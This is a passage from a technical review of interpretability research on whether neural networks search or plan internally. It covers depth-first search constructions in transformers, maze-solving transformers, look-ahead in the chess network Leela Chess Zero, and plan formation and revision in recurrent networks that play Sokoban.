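These experiments don't show how a network computes the next step of a trace, but Ma and Sojoudi give a possible mechanism for depth-first search on directed graphs. In their setting, the prompt lists the edges, the goal and the start, and the network writes one node at a time, including the nodes it returns to when it backtracks.

They first prove that a single layer is inefficient even at selecting a child. Suppose the prompt lists $M$ edges and ends with a node $q$, and exactly one edge starts at $q$. The network has to output the node where that edge ends. Each edge has separate tokens for its source and its target, and a single attention layer compares the target tokens with $q$ before they contain any information about their sources. The target tokens therefore pass the same information to the last position whichever edge starts at $q$, so that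 information has to cover all $M$ targets at once. On dense graphs of $N$ nodes, $M$ is of the order of $N^2$.

Size here means heads times vector length times precision. It measures how much information one layer can deliver to a single position, not the number of parameters or the running time. With a second layer, a size of order $N \log N$ is enough. This is close to the minimum, because the network has to distinguish $2^N$ possible sets of visited nodes, which takes at least $N$ bits. The second layer reduces the width needed, but the weight matrices still have on the order of $N^2$ entries, and the edge list of a dense graph still has on the order of $N^2$ tokens.

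In the two-layer construction, the first layer copies information from each token to the next one. After it, the target of each edge also holds the source, and each node in the written trace also holds the node written before it. The second layer has two heads:

- The forward head finds the edges that start at the current node and raises the scores of their targets. It also lowers the score of every node that already occurs in the trace, so only unvisited children keep a positive score.
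- The backtracking head looks at all moves into and out of the current node. It adds a point to the node that each move came from and subtracts one from the node that it went to. A visit to a child and the return from it cancel out, so only the parent keeps a positive score.

The forward head has the larger weight, for example 2 against 1, so the network returns to the parent only if no unvisited child is left.

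On the seven-node tree with the branches A→B→D→E and A→C→F→G, a network that has written A B D E D B has to choose the next node. The only child of B is D, which is already in the trace, so the forward head gives no node a positive score. The backtracking head uses the moves A→B, B→D and D→B. The first adds a point to A and the other two cancel out for D, so the network returns to A with a score of 1. A's child B is already in the trace, but C is not and scores 2, so the network moves to C next. Ma and Sojoudi prove that the highest-scoring node is a correct depth-first move at every point of any valid, unfinished trace, including on graphs with loops.

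With $k \geq 3$ layers, the network can also look ahead before each move. The second layer records which nodes are one step from the ends of each edge, and each layer from the third to the second-last doubles this distance. The last layer then checks whether the goal lies within $1 + 2^{k-3}$ edges of the current node through an unvisited child. If no child qualifies, the network makes an ordinary depth-first move. In the example tree, G is three edges from A. A three-layer network looks only two edges ahead, so at A it does not detect G and may explore B first. A four-layer network looks three edges ahead and goes directly to C. The construction lets every position attend to later ones, which ordinary language models do not allow.

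### Conditions for learning the two-layer method

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find the two-layer mechanism under restrictive conditions. They fix the first layer by hand, along with the parts of the second layer that determine what the heads copy. Training adjusts only the matrices that determine where the two heads attend, using gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

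All training examples use one graph shape and one trace through it. In this graph, a chain leads to a node with several children. Every permutation of the node labels appears with equal weight. The starting weights must be very small, and in two of the matrices the entries that match a node with itself must start slightly larger than the others. If all entries start equal, the backtracking head may never become active, depending on how one defines the derivative of ReLU at zero.

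Under these conditions the error falls towards zero on all directed graphs with the same number of nodes, not just those with the training shape. Ma and Sojoudi tested this with 16-node networks on 300 random graphs, and the networks soon chose correctly in nearly all of the 64,325 search states. The last errors to disappear were at nodes with an edge back to their parent, because the forward head also partly supports the parent at these nodes. Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer networks that learned all their weights. These also learned depth-first steps but needed longer training on larger graphs, so the theorem does not imply that ordinary training is easy.

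Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, argue that the number of layers limits how deep a tree a network can search. They assume without proof that a forward pass can handle only a certain tree depth per layer. This limit is hard to reconcile, as a general rule, with Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer construction, which can backtrack from any depth if the vectors are long enough and the trace records each move.

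Zhang and colleagues also trained 54 transformers on Countdown traces from breadth-first search, depth-first search or an equal mixture of the two. Among their medium and large networks with absolute position encodings, deep ones always beat wide ones, by up to 11 points. With rotary encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens, the gap fell below one point. This suggests that much of depth's apparent benefit came from the position encoding. In a mixture of traces, the same piece of search can appear early or late in the text, and with absolute encodings its attention scores depend on where it appears. Large, wide networks trained on the mixture reached 42% with absolute encodings and 54% with rotary ones.

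### The computation behind each written token

A network that writes correct depth-first traces for many unfamiliar graphs must have some way to distinguish visited from unvisited children and to find the parent, but the traces don't show how it does either. It could find the parent by cancelling moves, as in Ma and Sojoudi's construction, or by looking for the first occurrence of the current node and copying the node before it. The two methods agree on every valid trace. In A B D E D B, for example, the first B comes right after A, so both return to A.

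A network that writes a long trace may still do part of its search internally. On the example tree, the three-layer network may write the same ten nodes as the two-layer one, even though it checks before every move whether the goal is near. The Countdown network trained on shortened traces also does part of its search without writing it down. Even networks trained on full traces choose the next state to explore using an evaluation that the trace leaves out. This evaluation could be anything from a rough preference for certain sums to a look-ahead of several steps.

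A correct answer at the end of a trace also doesn't prove that the network derived it from the trace, as the maze networks trained on swapped A* traces showed. Gandhi, Qin, Moon and their colleagues measured accuracy, trace length and visited states, but did not test what the networks compute at each token. One way to test this would be to edit a trace. If we delete the return to D from the trace above, leaving A B D E B, the cancelling method gives A and E the same score because nothing offsets the move from E to B, but the method that looks for the first B still chooses A.

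## Look-ahead inside transformers trained on mazes and chess

Networks that learn to write out A* traces or other searches leave at least a partial record of their computation. When a transformer outputs only moves, any search it does happens inside the forward passes that choose those moves and does not appear in the output. Researchers have looked for this internal search in networks that solve small mazes and in the chess network Leela Chess Zero.

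### Reading a maze from one vector

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained transformers to solve mazes on small square grids. The prompt lists all pairs of connected squares in random order, then the start and the goal, and the network writes the path square by square. Their best network has 12 layers and 9.6 million parameters. Its training mazes had forks and were dense only within a 6×6 area. The table gives its results on new mazes without loops, in per cent.

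| Measure | 6×6 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the shortest path | 82.4 | 29.3 |
| Path never crosses a wall | 84.0 | 29.7 |
| Path ends at the goal | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| First step from the start correct | 86.7 | 60.2 |
| Random step within the path correct | 99.2 | 88.7 |

On the larger mazes, the network's paths still reached the goal almost every time, but usually by passing through walls. It had learned to end paths at the goal more reliably than to keep them in the corridors.

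Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last position before the path. Each probe predicts whether one square has a wall on one of its four sides, which makes 144 probes per layer for a 6×6 maze. The token at that position carries no information about the maze, so any maze information there must have arrived through attention. In networks that solved mazes well and had a readable map, the probes were more than 90% accurate, and in four of five such networks they were most accurate at layer 2. These average accuracies are slightly inflated because the outer walls are always present.

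Probes were most accurate on the best maze solver, and during training its map became readable at about the time its performance improved. But some other networks solved mazes well without a map that linear probes could read, and a smaller network trained on mazes without forks never developed a clear map. All of this evidence is correlational.

### Editing the stored map

Spies, Edwards and colleagues tested whether the path depends on the map in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024). They trained transformers on 5×5 mazes and sparser 6×6 mazes and picked two, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. The first, Stan, uses learned position encodings and solved 96.6% of mazes. The second, Terry, uses rotary encodings and solved 94.3%.

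In both networks, attention heads in the first layer copy information about the two squares of each connection to the semicolon that follows it in the prompt. To isolate individual connections, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a larger dictionary. Each connection had its own dictionary entry in Terry, while in Stan it was represented by two entries, one specific to the connection and one active at semicolons in general.

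They could then edit the network's internal representation of the maze. To add a connection, they set its entry to the highest value seen in a sample of mazes, and to remove one, they set it to zero. They made each edit at every semicolon and tried 200 examples per connection. In one example, switching on the entry for the connection between (1, 2) and (1, 3) changed Terry's path as if there were no wall between those squares.

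Adding connections worked more often than removing them. In Stan, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and removals never did, but the removal test was unfair because the mazes used for it had longer prompts than those in Stan's training data, and Stan failed on them even before any edit. To explain the general asymmetry, Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Later layers might also recover a removed connection from the coordinate tokens, which the edit leaves unchanged.

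The edits show that the stored connections influence the path, but not that the network searches, because every method of solving a maze needs to know which squares connect. Backward chaining uses this information, and so does a crude rule that steps to whichever open neighbour is nearest the goal. In the tree-solving network of Brinkmann and colleagues, joining the two ends of each edge was a preparatory step before climbing the tree. If an edit opens a wall next to the current square, the network only has to look up a neighbour. It would be better evidence of search if opening a distant wall changed the network's choice at the first fork, because the network would have to follow a corridor to detect the difference. Spies and colleagues report success rates for all edits together, so their results don't separate nearby edits from distant ones.

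### Chess positions that call for look-ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an external search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines only the part of the network that chooses moves, without the search program. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It receives the position as 64 tokens, one per square, and gives a probability for every legal move after a single forward pass. Its training targets came from the results of external searches but did not include the steps of those searches.

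Many chess positions don't require look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected those that probably do. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one winning move and a recorded best line of play. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's moves more than 10% probability. Of the rest, they kept only those in which Leela gave each of these moves at least 50% probability and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This left 22,500 puzzles.

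In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The share was 47% before the selection.

### What the future square contributes

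Leela computes the score of a move from the final vectors of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it reaches. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it also stores future moves on their squares, and trained a probe to find the square of the third move, $t_3$, given that of the first, $t_1$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\!\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right).$$

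Here $h_y$ is the activation vector at square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The probe scores each square by comparing its vector with that of the first move's square. The probe was 92% accurate after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

For activation patching, they changed a single piece or pawn so that the winning move no longer worked. They kept a change only if Leela then gave that move less than 10% probability while the small network's assessment of it hardly fell. They then patched activations from the changed position into Leela's run on the original position, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, fell.

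In early layers, the square with the changed piece had the largest effect, and in late layers the square of the first move did. In the layers between, the third move's square had a large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In the example, changing what Leela stores at h4 makes it less likely to move the knight to g6.

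One attention head carries much of this information to the first move's square. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. It often attends from the first move's square to the third's. When they set only this attention weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero instead had much less effect.

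Other heads attend between squares that a particular type of piece can move between. Jenner and colleagues counted 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the heads for the piece that makes the third move, they blocked information from leaving the square it moves to, except to the square it came from. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, whereas blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

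The results are weaker for puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In these puzzles, the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 weights combined. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search.

### Longer lines and competing moves

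Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice above has the pattern 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. Head L12H12 matters most for this pattern, but no single head stands out for 122 or 123.

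The fifth move's square had a strong effect in puzzles with the pattern 11223, where the player makes two sacrifices in a row, but hardly any in puzzles with the pattern 11233, where the fifth move is a capture. The seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than a probe on a random network. The evidence that the model considers the seventh move is therefore weak, though Cruz writes that it considers up to seven moves.

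To study competing moves, Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves at least 30% probability each and both led to predictable continuations. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line, so the choice between two moves depends partly on what happens later in each line. Attention head L12H12 appeared to carry information back within each line separately. The published groups contain between 36 and 111 puzzles, so the details are uncertain.

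Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. They approximated its attention and feed-forward layers with sparse components and traced which components influence each candidate move. The components behind different moves formed largely parallel pathways. This supports the idea that Leela evaluates several moves at once, but it could do so without looking beyond the first move.

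### Pattern recognition as a rival explanation

Leela could produce the same probe results without working out the consequences of any move. If many training games contained a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook checkmate on h4, the network could recognise the pattern, play the first move, and store the later squares as part of that pattern. A probe would then find h4 just as easily. The probe's 15% accuracy on a random network shows that it doesn't solve the puzzle itself, but not how Leela arrived at the square. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

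Patching rules out one version of this explanation, in which information about the squares of later moves is a by-product that no subsequent layer uses. But a stored pattern can also depend on h4, for example on whether the rook's way there is clear, so patching that square would disrupt the pattern too. The experiment also doesn't show how often Leela detects that a small change spoils a combination, because Jenner and colleagues kept only the changes that Leela responded to.

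The effect of blocking the piece heads is harder to explain as simple pattern recognition. No rook stands on h4 in the starting position, so information flowing from there along a rook's lines concerns a position that hasn't been reached yet. A pattern detector would have to represent what each piece would attack from its future square. If it did that for any piece and any square, it would be performing a step of look-ahead, so the dispute is about how general the mechanism is.

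Cruz's results are mixed on whether the model uses a general search procedure. Head L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, which suggests a reusable operation. However, L12H12 matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in the rest. This specialisation would be odd if the model used a single general search procedure.

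Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a different chess transformer on unfamiliar positions in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained the network, which has 270 million parameters, on moves chosen by the search engine Stockfish, and removed all training positions with more pieces of one type than a game starts with, or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network gave the complete solution to 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. It can't have memorised these positions, but it may have relied on familiar patterns, since an extra queen leaves most of them intact.

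The network did much worse on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights and four rooks against a black king. About 90% of its moves were legal, but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's ten best. Many moves are good on such boards, so this figure may understate how well it played. Mészáros and colleagues measured only outputs, so their results don't show whether the network looks ahead internally.

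### Solutions that the last layers override

Even if Leela looks ahead, the result may not determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out, for each layer, which move Leela would choose if the later layers added nothing. In some puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output didn't. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles using Jenner and colleagues' selection rules, except that Leela had to get the first move wrong.

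On unsolved puzzles, the third move's square still had unusually large effects when patched, and the probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The network therefore does not store the future move only because its first move is right. When the look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer, setting the single L12H12 weight to zero displaced that move in 29.9% of cases and left it first in the rest.

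Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a learned preference for safe play. Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, but Leela chose a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Its training objective did not favor these choices, since the search that generates its training targets spent 93.1% of its visits on the correct move when they ran it. Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in which Leela gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They trace this to components that give too much weight to a defensive concern about the pawn on g2.

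To test the explanation, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On 10,000 general puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. This shows that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but it is weaker evidence that the shift let Leela play solutions it had already found by looking ahead. With the same shift, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Aggressive moves are often correct in puzzles, so making the network more aggressive would help it solve more of them whether or not it had looked ahead.

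No study published up to October 2026 appears to have examined the internals of a transformer trained on Sokoban. Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers on the puzzle but analysed only the models' outputs. The known analyses of planning in Sokoban, including *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), are of recurrent networks, which can revise a plan over several steps of computation before they act.

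## How Sokoban-playing networks form and revise plans

Researchers have traced Sokoban plans in a recurrent convolutional network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which is not a transformer. Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced it in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). It applies the same small filters at every square of the board, and its internal state carries over from one move to the next. It learns by reinforcement learning, playing the game and adjusting its weights to earn more reward. It has no explicit world model to predict the board after a move, and no separate search program. Guez and colleagues still concluded that it plans, because it learned efficiently, handled more boxes than it had trained on, and solved more levels when given extra computing time before the first move.

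Many pushes in Sokoban can't be undone, because the worker can't pull boxes and has to stand to the left of a box to push it right. A box pushed into a corner stays there. A box at the mouth of a corridor can block the worker from everything behind it, even if the box is on a target. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an 8×8 area.

The standard version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs all of them three times for every move, with each run called a tick. The third layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so nine layers of computation precede each move. Each layer's state has 32 channels, each a grid with the same layout as the board. Every square therefore has its own 32 numbers in each layer, and the filters mostly combine these with the numbers of neighbouring squares.

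### Reading a plan from the network's state

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues require a planning network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and choose its actions because of them. The network doesn't need a world model, as long as it predicts consequences in some way.

To look for plans, Bush and colleagues defined two labels for each square. One gives the direction from which the worker will next step onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which the worker will next push a box off it. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. They could assign the labels only after an episode ended, because the labels describe what the network went on to do.

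They then trained linear probes, each with only 160 weights, to predict a square's label from its 32 numbers in one layer. Probes trained on the raw board did far worse. Giving them a 3×3 patch of squares helped considerably, but it hardly improved the probes trained on the network's state, so the state stores each square's label at that square.

The comparison shows that the probes did not compute the plan from the board. It is a weak test, though, because a single square of the raw board contains almost no information about later moves. The network's state could also contain features that merely correlate with its future behaviour, so the case that the network plans depends on how the labels change over time and whether they affect the moves.

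### Routes that grow and disappear

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded labels as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the first ticks of an episode, some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow during the same tick. In 1,000 episodes, the researchers made the worker stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The decoded plan matched the later moves better as the ticks went on.

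The evidence that the network evaluates plans is that it forms some routes and then replaces them. In one level, the shortest route for a box leads down a corridor, but a box there would cut the worker off from another box and its target. The network's state first contained this route, then a few ticks later a longer one that avoids the corridor. In another level, the network first routed two boxes to the same target, though one of them could reach only that target. After a few ticks, it had rerouted the other box to a different target.

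Bush and colleagues also changed levels during play. When they put a wall across a planned route, a new route replaced it in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan switched to it in three of five examples. They suggest that the network may stop searching once it has completed a route. After they removed the worker from the board, routes still grew between boxes and targets, although some later vanished for unknown reasons.

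These examples fit a procedure that checks whether a route is feasible. But the researchers designed the levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, and they don't report how often the network drops a bad route.

### Steering the worker

To test whether the plans cause the moves, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe has a vector $w_k$ for each label $k$, and adding this vector to the state $g$ at square $(x, y)$ pushes the network towards that label:

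$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the worker can take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the network chose the short option. They then added the vector for "never" along the short option and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows the percentage of levels the network solved the long way with these edits and with random vectors of similar size.

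| Layer edited | Worker's path, probe vectors | Worker's path, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probe vectors clearly worked better, but the random ones succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between the five sets. The researchers also repeated the "never" edit at every step, so it might only have blocked individual moves as they came up. Without this edit, success fell sharply for the worker's path and less for box routes.

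The result of another experiment is harder to explain as blocking. In 200 further levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target closes the corridor, and without extra time the network solved none of these levels. Bush and colleagues then edited the network's state at the entrance square only, so that it represented the worker as stepping onto that square later. When they made this edit in layer 2, the network often pushed the first box out of the way and solved the level. The edit did not specify that push, so the network had changed an earlier action that conflicted with the edited part of the plan.

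### Fifty steps ahead, and pacing

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters for two billion moves. It solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones. They trained a similar probe for box directions on hard levels, where greedy play fails. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They left out the first five steps of every episode, so this figure describes a plan that has had time to settle.

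They also edited single steps of a plan in ordinary play. An edit made a box move in the chosen direction in 49.3% of cases, and in 82.5% of cases at least one of the three alternative directions worked. For edits to the worker's path, the corresponding figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%. Once the edits stopped, the network usually went back to a better plan. The researchers suggest this may be because each edit changed only one square, while the state still held conflicting information about the others.

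Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network extra "thinking steps" at the start of a level, during which it received the same board again and the game ignored its moves. Six of these steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. On levels that the network could solve only with the extra steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early. The extra steps mainly prevented pushes that earned a quick reward but led it to fail the level. Beyond 16 steps, the success rate fell slightly.

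The trained network also gets extra time without any intervention, by moving the worker in a loop that touches no box and ends where it began. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. Each move subtracts 0.1 points, but putting a box on a target earns one point and finishing a level earns ten, so a few extra moves are worthwhile if they prevent a push that makes the level unsolvable.

They found 13,702 such loops in medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps. Several results suggest that the loops serve to improve the plan:

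- On hard levels, the decoded plan was worse when a loop started than at comparable times without a loop, with F1 scores of 51% and 68%. It then improved by 0.96 points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 otherwise.
- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops.
- When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the worker then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

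They also retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the network stood still, but the total number of steps spent in loops or standing still stayed about the same. Training had therefore made the network delay when its plan was poor, and pacing was the only way to delay in the original game. There was only weak evidence that the network keeps track of whether it is pacing. A probe for this reached an F1 score of 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes.

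### Channels that hold the plan

The follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examines the same network's weights and finds that the plan can be read without probes. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 20 represent box pushes and 10 represent the worker's movements, each in one direction. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the worker will push a box right from there. Another 29 channels combine several directions, and the researchers call all 59 "path channels".

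They tested this by erasing what a channel had stored from the previous step and letting the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels. Editing the channels for box moves changed the worker's action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the best probe had achieved.

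Some path channels store moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others store later moves. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the first push is done, then moves into a short-term channel.

The filters between these channels, also called kernels, build the routes. Let $R(x)$ be the value of a "box right" channel at square $x$, counting from left to right, and $D(x)$ the value of a "box down" channel at the same square. Without the network's gates and non-linear functions, and with its many channels reduced to two, an update looks roughly like this:

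$$R'(x) = s\,R(x) + a\,[R(x-1) + R(x+1)] - w\,D(x) + e(x).$$

The term with $R(x-1)$ extends a route forward, because a box pushed right from $x-1$ lands on $x$ and can continue from there. The term with $R(x+1)$ extends a route backward, because a box that has to leave $x+1$ can be pushed there from $x$. Other filters let a route turn, but their weights are smaller, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them.

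The term $e(x)$ comes from the board. It starts routes next to boxes and targets, and it is negative at walls and other places where a route must stop. The negative values help the network revise plans, because the filters that extend a route also carry negative values back along it. The term $-w\,D(x)$ makes the two directions compete. The stronger direction suppresses the weaker until only it remains, which the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism. Because $s$ is positive, each direction also reinforces itself.

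### One plan over several ticks

The follow-up study traces this process in a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down.

| Time | State of the plan |
|---|---|
| Step 1, second tick | Pieces of both routes exist at the box and at the target, and "down" and "right" are about equally strong on the box's square |
| Next four ticks | Both routes grow from both ends, turn the corner and stop at the target and at obstacles |
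| Step 2, third tick | "Down" suppresses "right" on the box's square |
| Step 3, second tick | The route that goes down first is complete |

"Down" wins because its self-reinforcement is slightly stronger, an arbitrary bias of the trained weights. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions in a similar level, both routes stayed active.

A network can also abandon a route that leads to a dead end. On a 20×20 board, one route grew backward from the target to a fork, where it could continue up or left. It went up, turned at a wall and then ran into a second wall. The negative value at the second wall spread back along the route and weakened it at the fork. The leftward branch then became stronger and met the route growing from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the plan went through the wall instead.

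They repeated this test on 512 levels, at points where a planned square lost more than half its value in one step after a neighbour had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses. The blocked routes described earlier therefore often disappear because a negative value on one square lowers the value of the next.

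Extra thinking steps let this process run longer before the worker moves. Bush and colleagues tested this in levels like those with the box at the corridor entrance, but they placed the worker right next to that box. When the corridor was 14 squares long, the network planned after three ticks to push the box straight onto the target at the entrance. Over five thinking steps, it extended the worker's planned route to the far box backward from the corridor's end. When the route reached the entrance, the network changed the direction of the planned first push, which left the corridor open.

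The network needed more thinking steps for longer corridors. It solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without any thinking steps, but needed two steps to do so for corridors of ten squares and three for 14. This is what we would expect if the network has to extend the route back to the entrance before it can detect the conflict. The filters would allow the route to grow faster, though, because each layer could in principle extend it by one square, and three thinking steps plus the first real move provide 36 layers.

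### Whether the network searches

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and picking the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They found no competing plans present at the same time and no value attached to each plan. They also found no clear relationship between how many thinking steps the network needed on a level and how many nodes A* expanded on it.

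The follow-up largely answers the first point, because its two-route example shows competing partial plans and a mechanism that selects between them. It also interprets a route's strength as a kind of value, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it. But this value does not measure the reward the network was trained for. In one test, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. It usually prefers short routes because they connect sooner, not because it compares their lengths.

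The researchers go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, the kind of learned optimiser that motivated the maze project of tilmanr and colleagues. They argue that it plans internally towards a learned value that differs harmlessly from the training reward. The mechanism selects among routes by a criterion that the researchers can locate in the weights. It is less clear whether that criterion is an objective, because the same results fit a procedure that joins boxes to targets and keeps whichever connection forms first, with no separate representation of a goal.

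The account is also incomplete. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Small, irrelevant changes to the board sometimes change the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which the network keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, a conflict it resolved in the examples of Bush and colleagues.

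One failure does support the proposed mechanism. After its output stage was replaced so it could play on larger boards, the network solved zigzag levels only up to 15×15 squares. The follow-up study found that routes on large boards fade as they get longer. Multiplying the state-update weights by 1.2 kept the routes strong enough for the network to solve zigzag levels up to 25×25, but multiplying them by 1.4 on a 40×40 board left the plan stuck in a loop.

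### One architecture on one kind of board

The most serious limit on these findings is that the DRC suits Sokoban unusually well. Its state has the same layout as the board, its filters combine information from neighbouring squares, and a move in Sokoban changes only neighbouring squares. Boxes and targets are also obvious places to start a route. A network without these advantages might learn a quite different algorithm.

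Bush and colleagues acknowledge that Sokoban is especially well suited to searching from both ends. They report signs of planning in DRCs with other numbers of layers and ticks and in a network without recurrence, along with preliminary signs in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. The follow-up found similar channels and filters in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different starting weights, so the finding doesn't depend on one training run. But the follow-up covers only one architecture, and the researchers say other networks, including transformers, might learn a different algorithm.

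### What a fixed-depth transformer could copy

Much of the mechanism does not need recurrence. A transformer that receives one token per square, as the chess network Leela does, could store each box's planned direction at that square's position. An attention head could read the neighbouring square and extend a route by one step, and a feed-forward layer could suppress the weaker of two directions. Because attention can reach beyond neighbouring squares, a transformer might also join long pieces of route at once, as in path merging, instead of adding one square at a time.

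Taufeeque and colleagues found some evidence that a fixed number of layers can form a plan. They trained a ResNet, a convolutional network with nine blocks and no memory between moves, on Sokoban. A probe that read all its layers predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for the DRC, and was about 80% accurate for moves 50 steps ahead. The ResNet computed its plan afresh for every move, and the plan did not improve during the episode. It solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with the DRC's 76.6%, although it has more than twice as many parameters. However, the probe shows only that the ResNet's activations predict its moves, and the two networks differ in more than recurrence.

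The DRC can continue an unfinished plan because it is recurrent. It can apply the same filters for as many ticks as it gets, so while the worker waits, it can extend a route, reach a wall and back up. If a dead end takes more steps to discover than a fixed-depth network has layers, running that network again on the same board won't help, because it repeats the same computation.

Language models keep activations from earlier tokens, but they don't pass the top layer's output back to the bottom, as the DRC does. An attention head in layer 5 can read only what the first four layers computed at earlier positions, so it cannot use a half-finished plan in layer 20. Extra tokens with fixed content let a transformer do more work in parallel, but they don't lengthen the chain of steps that depend on one another. To lengthen that chain, it has to apply its layers repeatedly, as looped transformers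 do, or write part of the search as tokens, as the Sokoban transformers of Lehnert and colleagues do with their traces. Pacing would help an ordinary transformer continue a plan only if the tokens it wrote while pacing carried part of that plan.

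## Internal search in pretrained language models

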